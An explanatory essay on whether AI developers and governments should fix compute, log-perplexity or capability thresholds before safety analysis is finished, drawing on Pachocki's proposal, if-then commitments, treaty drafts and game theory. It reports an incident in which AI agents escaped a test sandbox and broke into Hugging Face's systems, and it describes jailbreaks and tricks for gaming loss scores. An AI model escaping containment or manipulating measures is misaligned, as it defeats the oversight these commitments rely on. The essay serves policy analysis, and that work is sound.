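# Fixing capability or compute thresholds before safety evaluations are complete

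## What a threshold commitment is and when the evaluations come

A threshold commitment is a promise to take a stated action when some measure of an AI model reaches a stated level. The measure might be the amount of computation used to train the model, or the model's ability to help someone build a weapon. The action might be further testing, stronger safeguards or a halt. AI developers have published commitments of this kind since 2023, and rules in California and the European Union now call for them. Whoever writes one often has to pick the level before finishing the analysis that would justify that level over another.

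This difficulty became public in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in an essay published by the company that the leading developers agree on a common limit. None of them would cross it until researchers could better understand and monitor how AI models behave. He wanted to state the limit partly in log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text (lower is better). According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect. He expects new capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that this range is an extrapolation, not the limit he wants. He added that he does not know what those capabilities will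 be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. That admission could be a reason to agree on a number now, because dangerous capabilities may appear before the analysis is complete, or a reason to wait, because any number chosen today would be partly a guess.

### The life of one model

Much of the disagreement is about what a developer knows at a given moment and what it can still stop. As work on a model proceeds, the developer learns more about its dangers but has fewer ways to avoid them. The sequence below is simplified because, as Pachocki notes, newer methods blur the boundary between the phases of training.

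Development begins with the decision to train, when there is no model yet to test. The developer knows how much computation it plans to use and can extrapolate from how its earlier models turned out. It can also still stop everything, though that means a delay. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, did this in late 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His two main reasons were to better protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay.

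The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a very large body of text. The developer can track the model's log-perplexity throughout, but cannot tell from it which abilities will come with a given score. Pachocki writes that nobody could predict that strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics would appear at the scores where they did. In mathematics, OpenAI had been giving its models open research problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began only after it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. The developer can still abandon the run during pretraining, but from this stage on there are weights that could be stolen.

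In post-training, the developer draws usable skills out of the pretrained model by fine-tuning it on examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. Some dangerous abilities may become visible only at this stage. For instance, training a model to reason in written steps greatly increases what it can do without changing its log-perplexity. The developer can stop or redirect post-training and run interim tests, but a test of a half-finished model may understate what the finished one will be able to do.

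The developer then evaluates the model itself, testing what it can do and how it behaves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes how Anthropic tested one of its models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for risks related to biological weapons. (METR is an independent organisation that tests advanced models.) Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions. A developer knows more about its model after such tests than at any earlier point, though only about the dangers it thought to look for. The developer can still keep the model away from staff and customers, or delete it.

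Testing also carries risks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents (models that work on tasks with little supervision) had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to a METR investigation that Exame cites.

Internal use comes next, and public debate tends to overlook it. A company's staff may put a model to work, including on building its successor, before outsiders have access. A promise that applies only at release doesn't cover this stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much more capable model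 help build the next ones, except for safety work. Some models may already be stuck at this stage. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, refers to reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely.

Release comes last, and millions of users will then find abilities and weaknesses that the testers missed. The developer can respond by restricting or withdrawing a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that it has published, and anyone who holds them can train the refusals out of the model.

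### Two meanings of "before"

"Before the evaluations are complete" can refer to either of two unfinished pieces of work, and people arguing about early thresholds do not always say which they mean.

One is the threat analysis, which sets the threshold by estimating the level of capability or compute at which serious harm becomes possible. Google DeepMind's policy, excerpted by METR, describes the standard order, in which the company first traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. Other developers have published policies before finishing this analysis. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that Anthropic's October 2024 policy left its highest thresholds undefined because the company was still working on them. Magic, which develops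 coding models, instead published "illustrative" capability levels that would require strong safeguards, and committed to developing detailed tests for them before deploying its most advanced models.

The other is the model evaluation. In this case the threshold has already been set, a new model may be near it, and the tests are still running or have given unclear results. The developer then has to decide whether it may keep training, using or selling the model in the meantime.

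Justifying a threshold and measuring whether a model has crossed it are separate tasks, and either can be finished without the other. With a threshold for biological weapons, few people doubt that a model past it would be dangerous, but it is hard to tell whether a particular model is past it. With a limit stated in log-perplexity, the doubt would instead be over why the limit is set at that score. Pretraining routinely produces the score, so a developer would have little doubt about which side of the limit its own model was on, though comparing scores between companies is harder.

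Many arguments about early thresholds therefore apply to only one of the two cases. Nobody can say today what a model at 0.69 will be able to do, which is a reason to hesitate before setting a threshold there but doesn't affect whether a developer should release a model that biologists are still testing. Better laboratory tests would help settle the second kind of case but might not help with the first. To keep the threat analysis ahead of the models, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to define, for each serious risk, at least one tier that their model has not yet reached.

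### Triggers, limits and what they measure

Thresholds also differ in what they require of a developer. A trigger is a threshold that a developer may cross and carry on, but crossing it brings extra duties, such as testing, reporting or safeguards. A limit is a threshold that a developer may not cross until it has met a stated condition. Pachocki proposes a limit, with better monitoring as the condition. Setting the threshold too low matters much more for a limit, which can hold back a harmless model for months, than for a trigger, which produces some unnecessary paperwork and testing.

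A limit also has to specify which activity stops. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, set separate limits for deployment and development. The company graded each model from "low" to "critical" in several categories of risk, after taking safeguards into account. It could deploy only models graded "medium" or below, and it could continue developing only those graded "high" or below.

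Four measures are in use or under discussion, and they become readable at different points in the sequence above.

- Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP. A rule that developers must report every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (a made-up example) would be a compute threshold. A developer can work out roughly where it will land before it starts.
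- Training loss is the model's prediction error, here in the form of log-perplexity. On OpenAI's internal test data GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, so a promise not to go below some lower score would be a threshold of this type. The developer can read it during pretraining.
- Capability means what the model can do. OpenAI's current "high" threshold for biology and chemistry is an example. A model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could have done using the tools available in 2021. Only an evaluation can establish that.
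- Estimated risk combines the probability of a harm with its size. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* takes its example from aviation, where regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. An estimate of this kind needs both the evaluation and a finished threat analysis.

The Forum, an industry body, calls risk thresholds the most direct of the measures it compares but the hardest to apply to AI, because AI developers lack the long failure records that aviation regulators use. It regards compute as an initial filter at best. Most company policies use capability, which the Forum describes as a compromise because it is closer to the harm than compute and easier to measure than risk.

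### The if-then commitment

Most capability thresholds are part of what Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls an if-then commitment. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he gave the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay deployment or development if it needs time to put them there. He then worked through one case in detail.

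The case starts from a "tripwire" capability, where a model could interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon of mass destruction. Until now, such a person would have needed an expert adviser, so a model that could replace the expert would greatly increase the number of people capable of an attack.

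The developer must then put two safeguards in place. It may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting this advice, and it may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Karnofsky asks for both because neither is enough alone. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get around the refusals. Even if developers solved jailbreaks, a thief with the weights could still remove the refusal training.

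Under the last part, a developer that lacks the safeguards should not deploy "or even store" the model until it can protect it. So the same threshold is a trigger for a developer that has its safeguards ready and a limit for one that does not. Because the limit covers storage, a developer that trains such a model without adequate security is in breach as soon as the model exists, perhaps weeks before any test reveals the capability. Karnofsky accepts that the commitment probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, before the model reaches the tripwire.

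The wording of a threshold commitment affects when it applies. Karnofsky's condition is that the model *has* the capability, while Amazon's policy, as METR quotes it, applies safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed the threshold. Read literally, Amazon's wording doesn't require those safeguards while an evaluation is unfinished.

Karnofsky argues that people who disagree about whether catastrophic risks are close can still sign up to an if-then commitment, since they need only agree on what they would do if the capability appeared. This seems right, but it does not settle where to put the tripwire. He says the wisdom of any such commitment depends on the specifics of the risk, and in his example he assumes that some version exists whose benefits outweigh its downsides. Threat analysis is needed to find that version.

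### Where company thresholds came from

METR introduced the idea of a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, under which a developer would keep building larger models only as long as its safeguards kept up with its test results. Anthropic published the first such policy in September of that year. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Pistillo, a researcher at Apollo Research, finds the same two components in all three. The company states in advance the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue without further safeguards, and it commits to adding those safeguards or stopping if the conditions arise.

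Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to define thresholds at which risks would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Four more companies joined later, and seventeen Chinese developers made similar voluntary commitments. The Seoul signatories were to publish their policies by the Paris summit in February 2025, regardless of how far their threat analysis had progressed. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. All twelve provide for later changes to the policy.

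## The case for fixing the number early

Most people who want a limit fixed now doubt that anyone will know in time where serious danger begins. They also think a developer that already has a dangerous model is badly placed to start deciding what to do about it.

### Who would fix a limit now

The widest appeal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. It asks governments to agree on enforceable international red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and, from inside the industry, Pachocki. A red line here is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. The organisers give examples, such as systems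 that copy themselves without human authorisation, but endorse none in particular. They leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats, so the Call sets a deadline without fixing a number. The organisers argue that waiting longer could leave governments less room to intervene, both technically and politically.

In 2024, Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) named five red lines. These cover self-replication, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deception of a system's own designers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* puts the burden on developers to show that their systems will not cross these lines, but it sets no numerical threshold for any of them.

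*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four specify a compute threshold: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27.

The lowest threshold comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site.

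They chose these figures by looking at existing models, judging which amounts of compute appeared safe with the algorithms of mid-2025, and then aiming low. They did not estimate where the danger begins because, they write, "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels". DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would stop anyone from training another model like it from scratch. They aimed low because a limit set too high could do harm and because algorithms keep improving. By the estimate they use, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a run at the 10^24 FLOP limit would produce a model that today would take 27 times as much compute, or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. They would rather limit capability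 directly, but they see no way to predict confidently what a model will be able to do before someone trains it.

Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a training cap a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, and a cap of 10^20 FLOP per second on how fast a system may compute when in use. He says in a footnote that the training cap was higher than the compute used to train any AI system by March 2025, when he wrote, and accepts that a larger or smaller number might prove right as people learn more about how capability grows with compute. Both proposals start from the size of existing models, with Scher and colleagues' cap below some of them and Aguirre's above them all, and neither was based on a finished threat analysis.

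Treaty drafts generally set lower thresholds than legislation, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals. Their requirements can also be much stricter. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, whereas Scher and colleagues would forbid training at a tenth of that.

### Deciding after the money is spent

One argument for choosing the number early is that a developer will judge worse later, partly because its financial incentives change. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a model costs $1 billion to train and would then earn $3 billion. Before training, the project is worth $2 billion to the developer, so it would not begin if it expected the model to cost it $2.5 billion in accidents, lawsuits and lost trust. But if it learns of the danger only after training, the $1 billion is already spent, and release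 would bring in $3 billion against $2.5 billion in expected losses. The developer would reason correctly at each point and still release a model it would have refused to build. Aguirre similarly writes that once a company has built a system at great expense, "there will be enormous pressure to use or deploy it", and he would therefore stop before development.

Fixing the number early also guards against bias. Test results near a threshold are often unclear, and if the people interpreting them have a release date to meet and can still move the threshold, they may do so without feeling that they have broken a rule. A threshold they wrote down a year earlier is harder to adjust to fit the results. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the industry, warns that without predefined thresholds, decisions about safety measures "may become more ad hoc".

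The evidence for this bias among AI developers is mostly expert opinion. The largest collection of it is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD. They invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest AI researchers from outside it. In autumn 2024, 166 took part, though not all answered every question. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds averaged 1.54, second only to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). Participants agreed almost as strongly that companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold (1.44), and they firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone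 (−1.43).

These answers only partly support early thresholds. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether to fix a threshold before completing the analysis behind it, and participants also wanted thresholds to be justified (1.42) and "future-proof" (1.47), which the researchers interpret as frequently updated. The stronger worry was about who sets the threshold. A company that picks its threshold three years ahead does not know which model it will cover, but the company knows it will want to sell models, so it has a reason to set the threshold high from the start.

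Fixing the number early does more to prevent bias if somebody other than the developer has a say in it. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) note in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that regulators of food and medicines do not let manufacturers be the sole judges of safety. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set AI thresholds, with a margin for uncertainty. They call it "chilling" that Google alone decided where one of its thresholds lay, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next.

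### Promises that can be rewritten

A developer with good judgment may still have trouble getting others to believe its promise. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in 1977, in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, a government does not want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences. But people can work out that once the houses are standing, the government will prefer building a dam to letting them flood. So they build, and the government pays for the dam, even though it meant what it announced. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan when the government makes it but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out.

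A developer that promises to halt at some level of capability is in a similar position. Its rivals care less about what it intends today than about what it will want when it has trained a model that reaches that level and a competitor is close behind. If its own board can amend the policy, rivals will expect an amendment and keep racing, which gives the developer a stronger reason to amend. Rivals have some grounds for this expectation, since all twelve company policies that METR counted allow changes.

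Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by giving up options, provided the other side can see that it has done so, since private resolve does not change what anyone else does. For an AI developer, this would mean putting the limit where its own management cannot loosen it, such as in a law, a treaty, or a contract with a heavy penalty.

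A developer will also more readily agree to a limit while it is still far from reaching it. A number fixed early can still change, but the draft treaties restrict who can change it. Under Scher and colleagues' text, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless a council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change. Aguirre would let an international agency lower his cap to make up for better algorithms, and raise it only on strong evidence of safety, such as provable guarantees. Neither scheme would let a developer that had just reached the limit raise it by itself.

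### Two developers at the line

The form of the promise matters a lot, as a small example shows. Developers A and B are both approaching a limit, and each can stop at it or go past it. The points below count everything each developer cares about, including its own share of the danger.

| | B holds | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 0, B gets 12 |
| **A proceeds** | A gets 12, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

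Without a binding promise, A does better by proceeding, whatever it expects B to do. A gets 12 rather than 8 if B holds, and 4 rather than 0 if B proceeds. The same is true for B, so both proceed and get 4 each, although both would have preferred the 8 they would have got if both had held.

Suppose A promises to hold no matter what B does, and B believes it. B gets 8 by holding or 12 by proceeding, so B proceeds and A gets nothing. A careful developer that foresees this will not make the promise. Scher and colleagues think countries face the same difficulty. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

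A conditional promise does better. Suppose A binds itself to hold as long as B holds, and to proceed if B does. B then gets 8 if both hold and 4 if both proceed, so it holds. Neither developer needs to trust the other's good intentions, but each must be able to see whether the other is holding. Otherwise, B will suspect that A is secretly proceeding to get 12.

The example also shows how reliably A must detect a crossing by B. Suppose A notices a crossing with probability p and otherwise keeps holding. If B proceeds, it gets 4 when A notices and 12 when A does not, for an average of 12 − 8p. If B holds, it gets 8 for certain. So B holds only if p is at least one half. Below that, the conditional promise fails in the same way as the unconditional one.

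A precise number helps because A and B have to agree on what counts as crossing. If the line were "dangerous autonomy", A might sincerely believe that B had crossed it while B sincerely believed it had not, and one such misunderstanding would cut both their payoffs from 8 to 4. "More than 10^25 FLOP" is harder to dispute, at least among developers who count operations in the same way. Agreeing early also helps, because A and B face the same payoffs and the same bargain while they are level. Once A has a clear lead, proceeding may be worth more to it than anything B can offer.

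The table assumes a payoff of 8 for mutual restraint and only 4 for a race, but the gap between them depends on how dangerous the models past the line are. Two developers who thought the danger slight might put the race at 9, and would then prefer it to restraint. The threat analysis has to establish whether 4 or 9 is closer to the truth. The example shows how developers who already fear the same thing could hold each other to a limit, but it doesn't give other developers a reason to want one.

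### A common point and a date

Schelling also studied how people coordinate when they cannot bargain. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if neither could contact the other, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. The station's only special merit was that each person expected the other to think of it. A public threshold could help rival companies and governments coordinate in the same way. They may never agree on how dangerous AI is, but they could still agree on where to stop.

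Scher and colleagues find support for this in arms control, where numerical caps are common because they prevent disputes over the meaning of words. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Governments have also accepted caps below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The test ban is a less encouraging precedent, however, because verification was harder to agree on than the number. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better ways to verify the size of explosions.

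Advocates of compute caps have not converged on an obvious number. The four figures that Koopmanschap and Barten list differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Governments may find it easier to agree on which dangers to cover. The organisers of the Global Call report that participants in each of their workshops independently raised the same six areas of risk, including help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and offensive cyber capabilities.

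A threshold known in advance also lets people prepare. The Frontier Model Forum points out that safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber risks can take a lot of money and time to build. If the threshold exists before development starts, the developer, regulators and companies that deploy models can all begin work. Newman and colleagues describe how Google reported in March 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks. Google thought later versions might reach the threshold itself within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards. It could do so because it had already defined both levels. This is good evidence that early thresholds help with planning, though it is Google's own account, and the threshold already had a threat analysis behind it.

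### Errors that cannot be undone

Many advocates want to set the limit before evaluations are complete mainly because setting it too high is a much worse mistake than setting it too low. A limit that is too high lets a dangerous model through, and the harm may be permanent, while one that is too low makes developers hold back a harmless model until somebody raises the limit. Aguirre sees an "enormous asymmetric benefit in waiting versus rushing", because almost everyone could still enjoy the rewards of advanced AI later.

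Let p be the probability that models past the limit would cause a catastrophe, H the harm if they did, and D the harm from delaying them if they would not. The limit is worth having when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × D. If H is a thousand times D, that is true once p exceeds about one in a thousand. Few signatories of the Global Call would estimate p to be lower than that.

Scher and colleagues add that waiting can close off options even if no catastrophe follows. Until someone trains a dangerous model, governments need to control only training. After that, they must also control who runs it, which requires far more intrusive monitoring. Meanwhile, AI chips keep spreading, and states may start building secret facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed to violate a treaty shrinks, the search for hidden data centres would fail first, because small ones look like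 ordinary buildings. Governments may therefore be unable to enforce in a few years a limit that they could enforce now.

I find no easy answer to this argument in general terms, but it does not choose a number.

The inequality that favours a cap of 10^24 over no cap also favours 10^22 over 10^24, and so on down, until the harm from delay matches the expected harm it prevents. Finding that point requires estimating p and D at each level, which brings back the threat analysis. Some of the harm from delay is also irreversible. Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would arrive later and calls this "a real cost", and patients who die in the meantime will never benefit from them. The argument does establish that someone who has to choose before the analysis is finished, and who takes the chance of catastrophe seriously, should choose a number that is probably too low.

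### Whether speed limits are a good comparison

Critics object that a number chosen this way is arbitrary. Schuett and colleagues ran a public consultation alongside their survey, and one participant warned that a compute threshold set too low would subject too many models to scrutiny, while one set too high would be "decorative".

Defenders can reply that speed limits are arbitrary too. Driving at 51 kilometres an hour is barely more dangerous than driving at 50, but a limit of 50 works because drivers know it, the police can measure it, and drivers don't have to judge what speed is safe when they are running late. This is a fair reply to anyone who asks why the cap should be 10^25 FLOP and not 1.1 × 10^25. Any exact cutoff is open to the same objection, and A and B needed an exact cutoff in the example above.

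The comparison with speed limits is a much weaker reply to someone who asks why the cap should be 10^25 and not 10^27. Road authorities argue about 30 against 50 because long experience of crashes has ruled out most other values. The drafters of AI treaties face uncertainty more like the range from 5 to 5,000 kilometres an hour. Speed also causes damage directly, since the energy of a collision rises with its square, whereas compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Road authorities can also adjust a limit after watching the accident figures. If everyone obeys a compute cap, there are no such figures for models above it, so the evidence for raising it would have to come from research on smaller ones.

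Nuclear regulation may be a better comparison. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that nuclear operators must prove an extraordinarily low probability of failure before they start up a plant, even if they do not yet know how to design one that reliable. The required level of safety depends on how much protection people need, and a developer's inability to meet it is no reason to relax it. A society can set that kind of number early, because deciding how much risk to accept doesn't require knowing what the next model will do.

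Turning an acceptable risk into a FLOP count or a log-perplexity score does require that knowledge. But enforcing the risk figure directly is also hard. Participants in Schuett and colleagues' survey agreed that reliable methods for estimating AI risk are lacking (1.23). Their average response was exactly zero when asked whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically rule out deployment, which the researchers attributed mainly to how unreliable those estimates are.

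## The case for waiting until the analysis is done

Risk estimates that are too unreliable to rule out a deployment are also a poor basis for a threshold set as a FLOP count or a loss score. One response is to wait until the threat analysis is finished before setting a threshold. People who take this view can share every worry of those who want an early limit and still think that a badly chosen number does harm, because it distracts from the real danger while it is in force and makes the next number harder to agree on once it fails. Few people hold this view about every kind of threshold, and most of the arguments for it come from critics of particular numbers. One of the most useful critics is Chris Painter, who leads the policy team at METR and describes the difficulties of the commitments he helps companies write.

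### Measuring the wrong thing

A threshold chosen early may guard against a danger that later looks secondary. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, recalls that some of the first company policies referred to autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to spread across the internet and pay for its own computing through fraud. He now considers automated AI research the more important turning point because, he argues, once models can improve themselves, nobody can confidently put an upper bound on their other abilities. As he remembers it, the initial policies did not cover that danger. Companies could add it by amending their policies, but the parties to a treaty with the same gap would have had to negotiate again.

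Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research arm, made a similar objection to compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and argued that governments overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities emerge at which scale. One of her main reasons, restated in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is that a finished model can do much more if it reasons in steps, looks things up, or produces many answers and picks the best, none of which adds to training compute.

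Events since then, including the surprises Pachocki describes at OpenAI, have supported her on prediction. Pachocki's figures also show how much a measure of pretraining can miss. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in log-perplexity, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit set a little below GPT-4's log-perplexity would have allowed most of that progress.

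Hooker also questioned whether bigger is always better, but later results give this doubt less support. Pretraining scores began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and the breakthroughs in mathematics followed. thezvi warns that the better scores may not have caused the breakthroughs, since everything else was improving at the same time. Still, a regulator who stopped tracking pretraining in 2024 would have missed this important change.

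Supporters of compute thresholds reply that they never meant compute to be the only measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the thresholds as one tool among many, supplemented by capability thresholds. This is a good answer for a trigger but a weaker one for a limit, because a limit could hold back a harmless model while a more dangerous one below it went ahead. Loss has the same problem. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, favours shared measures for pacing AI development, but notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning.

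### Training and testing to the number

Once crossing a threshold has consequences, developers have a reason to change whatever it measures. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that small companies already want to train more cheaply, and a compute threshold gives them another reason, since a cheaper run also avoids scrutiny. One routine method is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gets similar abilities with much less compute. Another is fine-tuning an existing model, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining.

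Developers can game a loss score with cruder tricks. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so it is infinite if the model gave even one of those tokens a probability of zero. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical, very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It would have the worst possible score but lose almost no ability.

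Any auditor would notice a missing letter, but a developer could make a smaller change. Suppose a model scores 0.69, measured in natural logarithms, and its developer makes it reserve 7% of its probability at every step for a meaningless symbol that never appears in the test text. Each correct token now gets 93% of its former probability, which adds −ln(0.93), or about 0.07, and raises the score to 0.76. Anyone can restore the original model by telling it to ignore the symbol.

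An auditor with access to the code would probably catch this too. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases where nobody can tell whether a change is a trick. A developer might switch to a different training objective, or alter its tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens), for good technical reasons and raise its score as a side effect. It could also fully comply with the limit and put the effort it saved into post-training. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher.

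The weak point of capability thresholds is the choice of tests. To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer should give it harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail. Painter says that companies easily slip into a looser, exploratory account of what the model did on the tests they happened to run. A reader of a long list of results may not notice that none of them shows the limit of what the model can do.

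Waiting would not remove this problem, however. Without a number, a developer would have to persuade somebody that its model is safe, and Larsen and colleagues consider a promise to write a convincing safety case easier to game than a perplexity limit. In Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, published within hours of OpenAI's proposal, David Manheim criticises the proposal but also thinks that the perplexity of a pretrained model is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives. Waiting could still give people time to find ways of gaming the measure before anyone depends on it.

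### Limits that do not last

A limit fixed early and set low, as in MIRI's draft, is likely to hold back models that turn out to be harmless. Pressure to lift the limit would then grow, and if the limit collapsed, the situation could be worse than before, because researchers would have kept finding better algorithms that the limit stopped them from using. If those algorithms increase effective compute threefold each year, as MIRI's draft assumes, a limit that collapsed after two years would let a developer increase effective compute ninefold at once. Someone could also steal the unused algorithms while the limit was in place.

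Larsen and colleagues accept that this build-up, which they call an overhang, is a serious drawback of Pachocki's proposal, but they still favour the proposal. They think nearly every way of slowing AI creates an overhang, and that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the later burst of progress does more damage than the extra time did good.

A limit may also fail because nobody can meet the condition for lifting it. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that no one knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that people are unlikely to find out soon. Painter describes the same difficulty with security. For a model that could automate AI research, a commitment might require protecting the weights against theft by a foreign state, and security experts disagree about whether a company can do that. Even lower levels of protection can be too much for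 a small developer; one told Painter it might have to halt its research and move its entire team of thirty to security.

The best reason to work out what a threshold will require, and whether anyone can do it, before announcing the threshold is that people have little reason to believe the next promise from someone who couldn't keep the last one. But this only justifies waiting for the analysis of the safeguards, which is a smaller job than finding the exact level at which a model becomes dangerous.

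### Holding back alone

In the two-developer example, a developer that promised to hold no matter what its rival did ended up with nothing. Real companies expect some loss of this kind. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Amodei has also written that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026.

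Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, a sceptical comment on the September 2026 calls to slow down, cites the Boeing 737 Max. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations, and people died. On this account, commercial rivals rarely hold back, so slowing down would take cooperation between companies and between countries. President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

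Stopping may harm more than the careful developer's profits. If others continue, the most capable models will come from companies that made no such promise, and the public may be in more danger than before. Painter noticed developers asking about this after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models. The early proposals for responsible scaling policies included an escape clause that let a developer continue if it thought the risk from AI was already intolerable and that stopping would make it worse. But the developer would have to tell the authorities and its own staff, be open with the public, and call for the state to step in.

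Painter thinks it quite likely that developers will feel pressure to cross their thresholds because someone else has. He would still prefer that they have thresholds. He argues that if several companies admit to crossing lines they would have liked everyone to respect, the public and governments can see the coordination problem and may know how to solve it.

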